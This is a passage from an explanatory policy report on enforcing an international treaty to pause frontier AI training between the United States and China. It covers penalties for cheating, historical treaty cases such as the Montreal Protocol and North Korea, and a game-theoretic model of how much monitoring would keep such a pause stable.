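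Better technology may not remove the trade-off between catching violations and protecting secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that as AI gets better at analysing monitoring data, it will help inspectors detect cheating but also infer secrets that the host never meant to reveal. The paper also examines a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but would not have to stop them. This would give each country some warning of the other's progress, but a country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to agree.

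Political change may make governments more willing to accept inspections. In a later book on arms control, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can lead rivals to agreements they had avoided. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception take a risk on intensive inspection.

No method will remove all doubt, so governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to help distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements, not technical ones. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August did not cover underground tests. An AI treaty could be a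 similar compromise, with rules for the giant data centres that satellites can see and none for smaller or military sites.

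## What could be done to a country caught cheating?

Finding a secret AI project deters cheating only if the cheater faces consequences. In the earlier formula, p, the chance of detection, depends on inspectors, while L, what a cheater loses if caught, depends on the other governments. Those governments also have to act within the response window, the time in which a breakout (a secret or sudden advance by a party that had promised restraint) can still be undone.

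Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a government that suspects a breach notifies the other side, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is unconvincing, the treaty's Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council then finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from hacking to military strikes.

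The council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could stop enforcement by blocking an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself. The draft partly avoids this problem by letting a government with credible evidence take protective action on its own as a last resort, which the council then reviews. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a proportionate action, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise if missiles are hitting its data centres.

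Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects penalties to do little against the strongest countries. Finke assumes that China and the NATO members agree to limit training compute, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. A great power that cheated would then suffer only minor material harm, so its main reason to comply would be its reputation. A good reputation matters most to a country that expects to keep gaining from trade, and Finke is unsure whether countries with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with those without it.

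### What each response needs

| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming one's own development | Chips and staff ready to restart, and time to do it | It brings back the race that the treaty was meant to prevent |
| Trade and chip sanctions | Suppliers who agree, and goods the cheat cannot make | The cheat finishes with the chips it has, or imposes sanctions of its own |
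| Withdrawing shared benefits | Benefits that the cheat already has and wants to keep | The cheat loses a reason to comply |
| Force | A known target, and a country that will not strike back | War, or a project that rebuilds in secret |

#### Resuming development

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which chips would prove how their owners had used them but could not enforce the rules. Each country would know that if it stopped complying, the others would probably stop too, leaving them all in more danger.

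Resuming the AI development that a treaty had paused is probably the easiest threat to believe, because a country needs no vote and no help from allies to do it. But resuming only removes the advantage that the cheater gained from other countries' restraint, so it would do little to deter a government that would rather race. It also works only if companies can resume quickly, which they could not do if their researchers had left.

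International law could also delay a response to cheating. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may suspend a treaty that the other side has seriously broken, but it normally has to give at least three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. An AI treaty would need to let countries suspend it sooner.

#### Sanctions

Sanctions failed to stop North Korea, one of the world's most isolated economies, from building nuclear weapons, and China would be much harder to isolate. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in cars and missiles. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export several of these metals. Within two months, some car factories in the United States and Europe had stopped production for lack of magnets. The United States would have to expect similar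 retaliation if it punished China for breaking an AI treaty.

Chip sanctions may also come too late. They stop new deliveries, but a country that has already hidden enough chips could finish a forbidden training run without buying more.

#### Withdrawing shared benefits

A country that breaks the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests an AI version, in which chips need a licence to keep working and the licences of a country that cheats can be revoked. Revoking licences would work much faster than a ban on sales because it would stop chips the country already had. Finke mentions a similar arrangement, in which countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Neither is possible with today's chips, and a country that makes its own chips could secretly leave out these controls.

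North Korea's case shows how withdrawing benefits as a penalty can backfire. Under a 1994 agreement, the country froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In 2002 American officials accused it of secretly working to enrich uranium, and that November the United States and its partners suspended the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. It may have been planning to build one anyway, but losing the oil removed one reason to wait.

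North Korea also used the treaty's exit clause, although Finke points out that the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal as legitimate. An AI treaty would probably need such a clause too, since governments may refuse to sign something they can't leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on a case in which a country outside the treaty gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice immediately would be free to respond when the new one opened.

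#### Force

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in an air strike in June 1981. Iraq then started a larger and more secret nuclear programme, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. An attack on a data centre could likewise lead a country to start a larger and more secret AI programme if it still had chips and engineers elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues try to limit the use of force. Their rules would require a government that attacks to publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and would forbid it from using the attack to take territory or change a regime. This might reassure a small country that it was not being invaded. The rules would help less between the United States and China, where threatening sabotage already carries a risk of nuclear war.

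### Do treaties with penalties work better?

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the first systematic review of whether treaties achieve their aims. They looked for every study that had measured the effects of a treaty between more than two countries. One of the researchers told *Nautilus*, in the interview *Do International Treaties Work*, that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. About 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

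The team put the results on a common scale and compared six policy areas. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. As groups, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect, and a few may have done harm.

The researchers then asked whether a treaty's design made a difference outside trade and finance. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that enforcement clauses were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results. These clauses provide for penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. The Council of Europe's AI convention relies on oversight and reporting.

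This is some evidence for putting penalties in an AI treaty, but it does not prove that the penalties caused the better results. Governments that accept penalties may be the ones that already intended to comply, a problem von Stein also found in Simmons's study of the International Monetary Fund. The review also left out two-country treaties, including most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. Inspections are still useful despite the finding on transparency, because governments need evidence of a breach before they can punish it.

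Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties seemed to achieve less when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because each country weakened the text a little. That is a reason to start an AI treaty with a few governments.

### How the Montreal Protocol made compliance pay

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFC-11 and other ozone-destroying chemicals, is one of the environmental treaties that worked. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) credits much of its success to a ban on members trading the restricted chemicals, or products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out therefore could not sell members refrigerators that used those chemicals.

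The trade ban made joining more attractive as membership grew. Suppose a country saves 20 a year by staying out but loses 1 a year for every member that stops trading with it. Staying out gains it 10 a year when the treaty has ten members but loses it 26 a year when there are 46. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* gives 46 as the number of initial ratifications. These included the biggest producers, and by 2009 every country had joined. Rich members also paid developing countries' costs through a fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

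Threats usually become less believable as they become more severe, because carrying them out also hurts the country that made them. Barrett explains that the Montreal Protocol's trade ban was an exception because members had their own reason to impose it, though they never had to. Without the ban, production could have moved to countries with no limits, and members would have lost business without any benefit to the ozone layer.

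A penalty for staying out of a treaty must also cover members that break its rules, since countries could otherwise escape it just by joining. In 1995, Russia admitted that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and tied financial help to its progress. Russia closed its last factories for them in 2000.

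#### Two other penalties

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, had a much weaker penalty. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in one period had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. Barrett objects that this relied on the offender to punish itself. The country also had to consent to its own limit for the next period, so it could demand one high enough to offset the penalty, or accept a strict one and miss it again.

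Under World Trade Organization rules, the injured party imposes the penalty. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the organization's judges ruled against them. The European Union then prepared its own tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that George W. Bush needed to win in the 2004 presidential election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to start.

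#### An AI equivalent

An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol by requiring its members to sell AI chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power only to countries that accept inspections. A member caught cheating would lose access on the same terms as an outsider. By Barrett's reasoning, the threat would be fairly believable because sellers would be protecting themselves from an uninspected buyer who could use the chips for a forbidden training run. Most countries import all their advanced chips, so they would have a strong reason to join.

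China has less reason to worry about being cut off from chips, because Washington already denies it the best ones. A treaty could use the threat of ending chip sales to deter Chinese cheating only if it first allowed those sales. Plan A would allow them, but Amodei's proposal would not.

The Montreal Protocol also had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Barrett notes that substitutes for the chemicals were cheap, and the companies making the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. No cheap substitute exists for a frontier model. A trade ban also keeps hurting a factory that makes a banned chemical, because the factory needs customers every year. But a government seeking a military advantage may need only one successful training run.

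### How long the threat to restart would work

Trade penalties are slow, so a treaty between the United States and China would probably depend on the threat to resume development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how much monitoring that threat requires and how long it would keep a pause in place.

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research. If the follower then cheats and the leader stays paused, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and uses them to calculate the 81 per cent.

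#### The payoffs

Each government can keep the pause or secretly advance. The table gives the payoff to one of them before it pays for monitoring.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **It advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan calculates these numbers from invented values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, which the two share equally unless one takes all of it by breaking out while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and a country that breaks out alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

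Without monitoring, an agreement to pause AI programmes is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring allows a government that catches its rival cheating in time to restart its own programme. Its threat to do so is believable because its payoff from racing is 1.0, compared with 0.6 from waiting. The cheat also gets 1.0, instead of the 3.2 it had hoped for.

#### Why a 32 per cent chance is enough

Let P be the chance that the other side discovers a breakout in time. A government that cheats can expect

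P × 1.0 + (1 − P) × 3.2.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this is no more than 2.5, which requires P to be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or 32 per cent. These two numbers are the gain G and the loss L in the earlier formula. A country that cheats risks 1.5, the difference between restraint and a race, to gain 0.7, so cheating is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than two times in three.

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that it would discover an ongoing breach. The chance of at least one discovery within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32 per cent,

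m = 0.383 / w,

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5. With a 12-month window, m has to be 0.0319, a rate at which a discovery takes 31 months on average.

The two governments also have to be willing to pay for monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from restraint compared with a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × m for each of them, so neither would pay for an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. That is more than the 0.0319 they need, so the agreement is possible at the start.

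Deterring a breakout takes less monitoring than making sure that one would fail. In this example, a government that cheated under the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for. The minimum deters cheating only if both governments calculate the way the model assumes.

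#### Why the pause runs out of time

Companies keep adding chips during the pause, to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes their total computing power doubles every six months. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a follower that cheats later has more chips and can close it faster. This leaves the governments less time to detect the cheating, so they need more monitoring to get the same 32 per cent chance of detection.

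| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from restraint after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After two years, the governments could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would be so burdensome that each would prefer the race, which has a payoff of 1.0. They would begin to prefer it 18.9 months into the pause, when the window falls to 6.89 months (0.383 / 0.0556). The pause in Plan A lasts about five years.

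#### What would give it longer

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

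Cheaper monitoring helps most. If it cost half as much, the pause could hold until month 31.8, after which a cheating country would not have time to catch up before the pause's planned end at month 36. Shared safety research also helps because it makes restraint safer and therefore more valuable, so each side is less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspections. Growth in computing power also has a large effect, so a treaty could last longer if it limited new chips as well as training, but the Scher draft lets chip production continue.

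Better security against copying would slow a follower down. Halving its copying rate raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Plan A's rule that companies publish their methods would probably speed the follower up.

The pause is harder to maintain when the two countries are more evenly matched. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. The two countries would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and they would never agree to it at Gan's baseline cost. This complicates Plan A, which tries to win China's consent by keeping the two countries level.

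#### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on numbers that no one has measured. Gan calls the payoffs and the monitoring cost illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The pattern is more reliable. Whatever the payoffs, a rival that gains computing power while its models do not improve will need less time to catch up.

The model counts only the resources that monitoring uses. It leaves out the danger that inspectors will learn military or commercial secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason that arms control is rare. If the model included this danger, governments would accept less monitoring and the pause would end sooner. The model also assumes that every reported breach is real, but the sensors that researchers have tested sometimes raise false alarms, which could end a treaty that both sides were keeping.

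Gan also has to assume that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes its paused models. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader's paused models after a year. Yet even if the leader does nothing until the pause ends at month 36, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout therefore matters only if it can use its temporary lead, for instance to gain a military advantage.

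The threat to restart also becomes less believable as the race becomes more dangerous. The payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries advance, but in the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model, the chance is 80 per cent if the race begins at the start of the pause. At that level, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so the rival would have no reason to fear discovery. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. With these risks and the baseline cost of monitoring, the pause can hold only from then until month 10.4.
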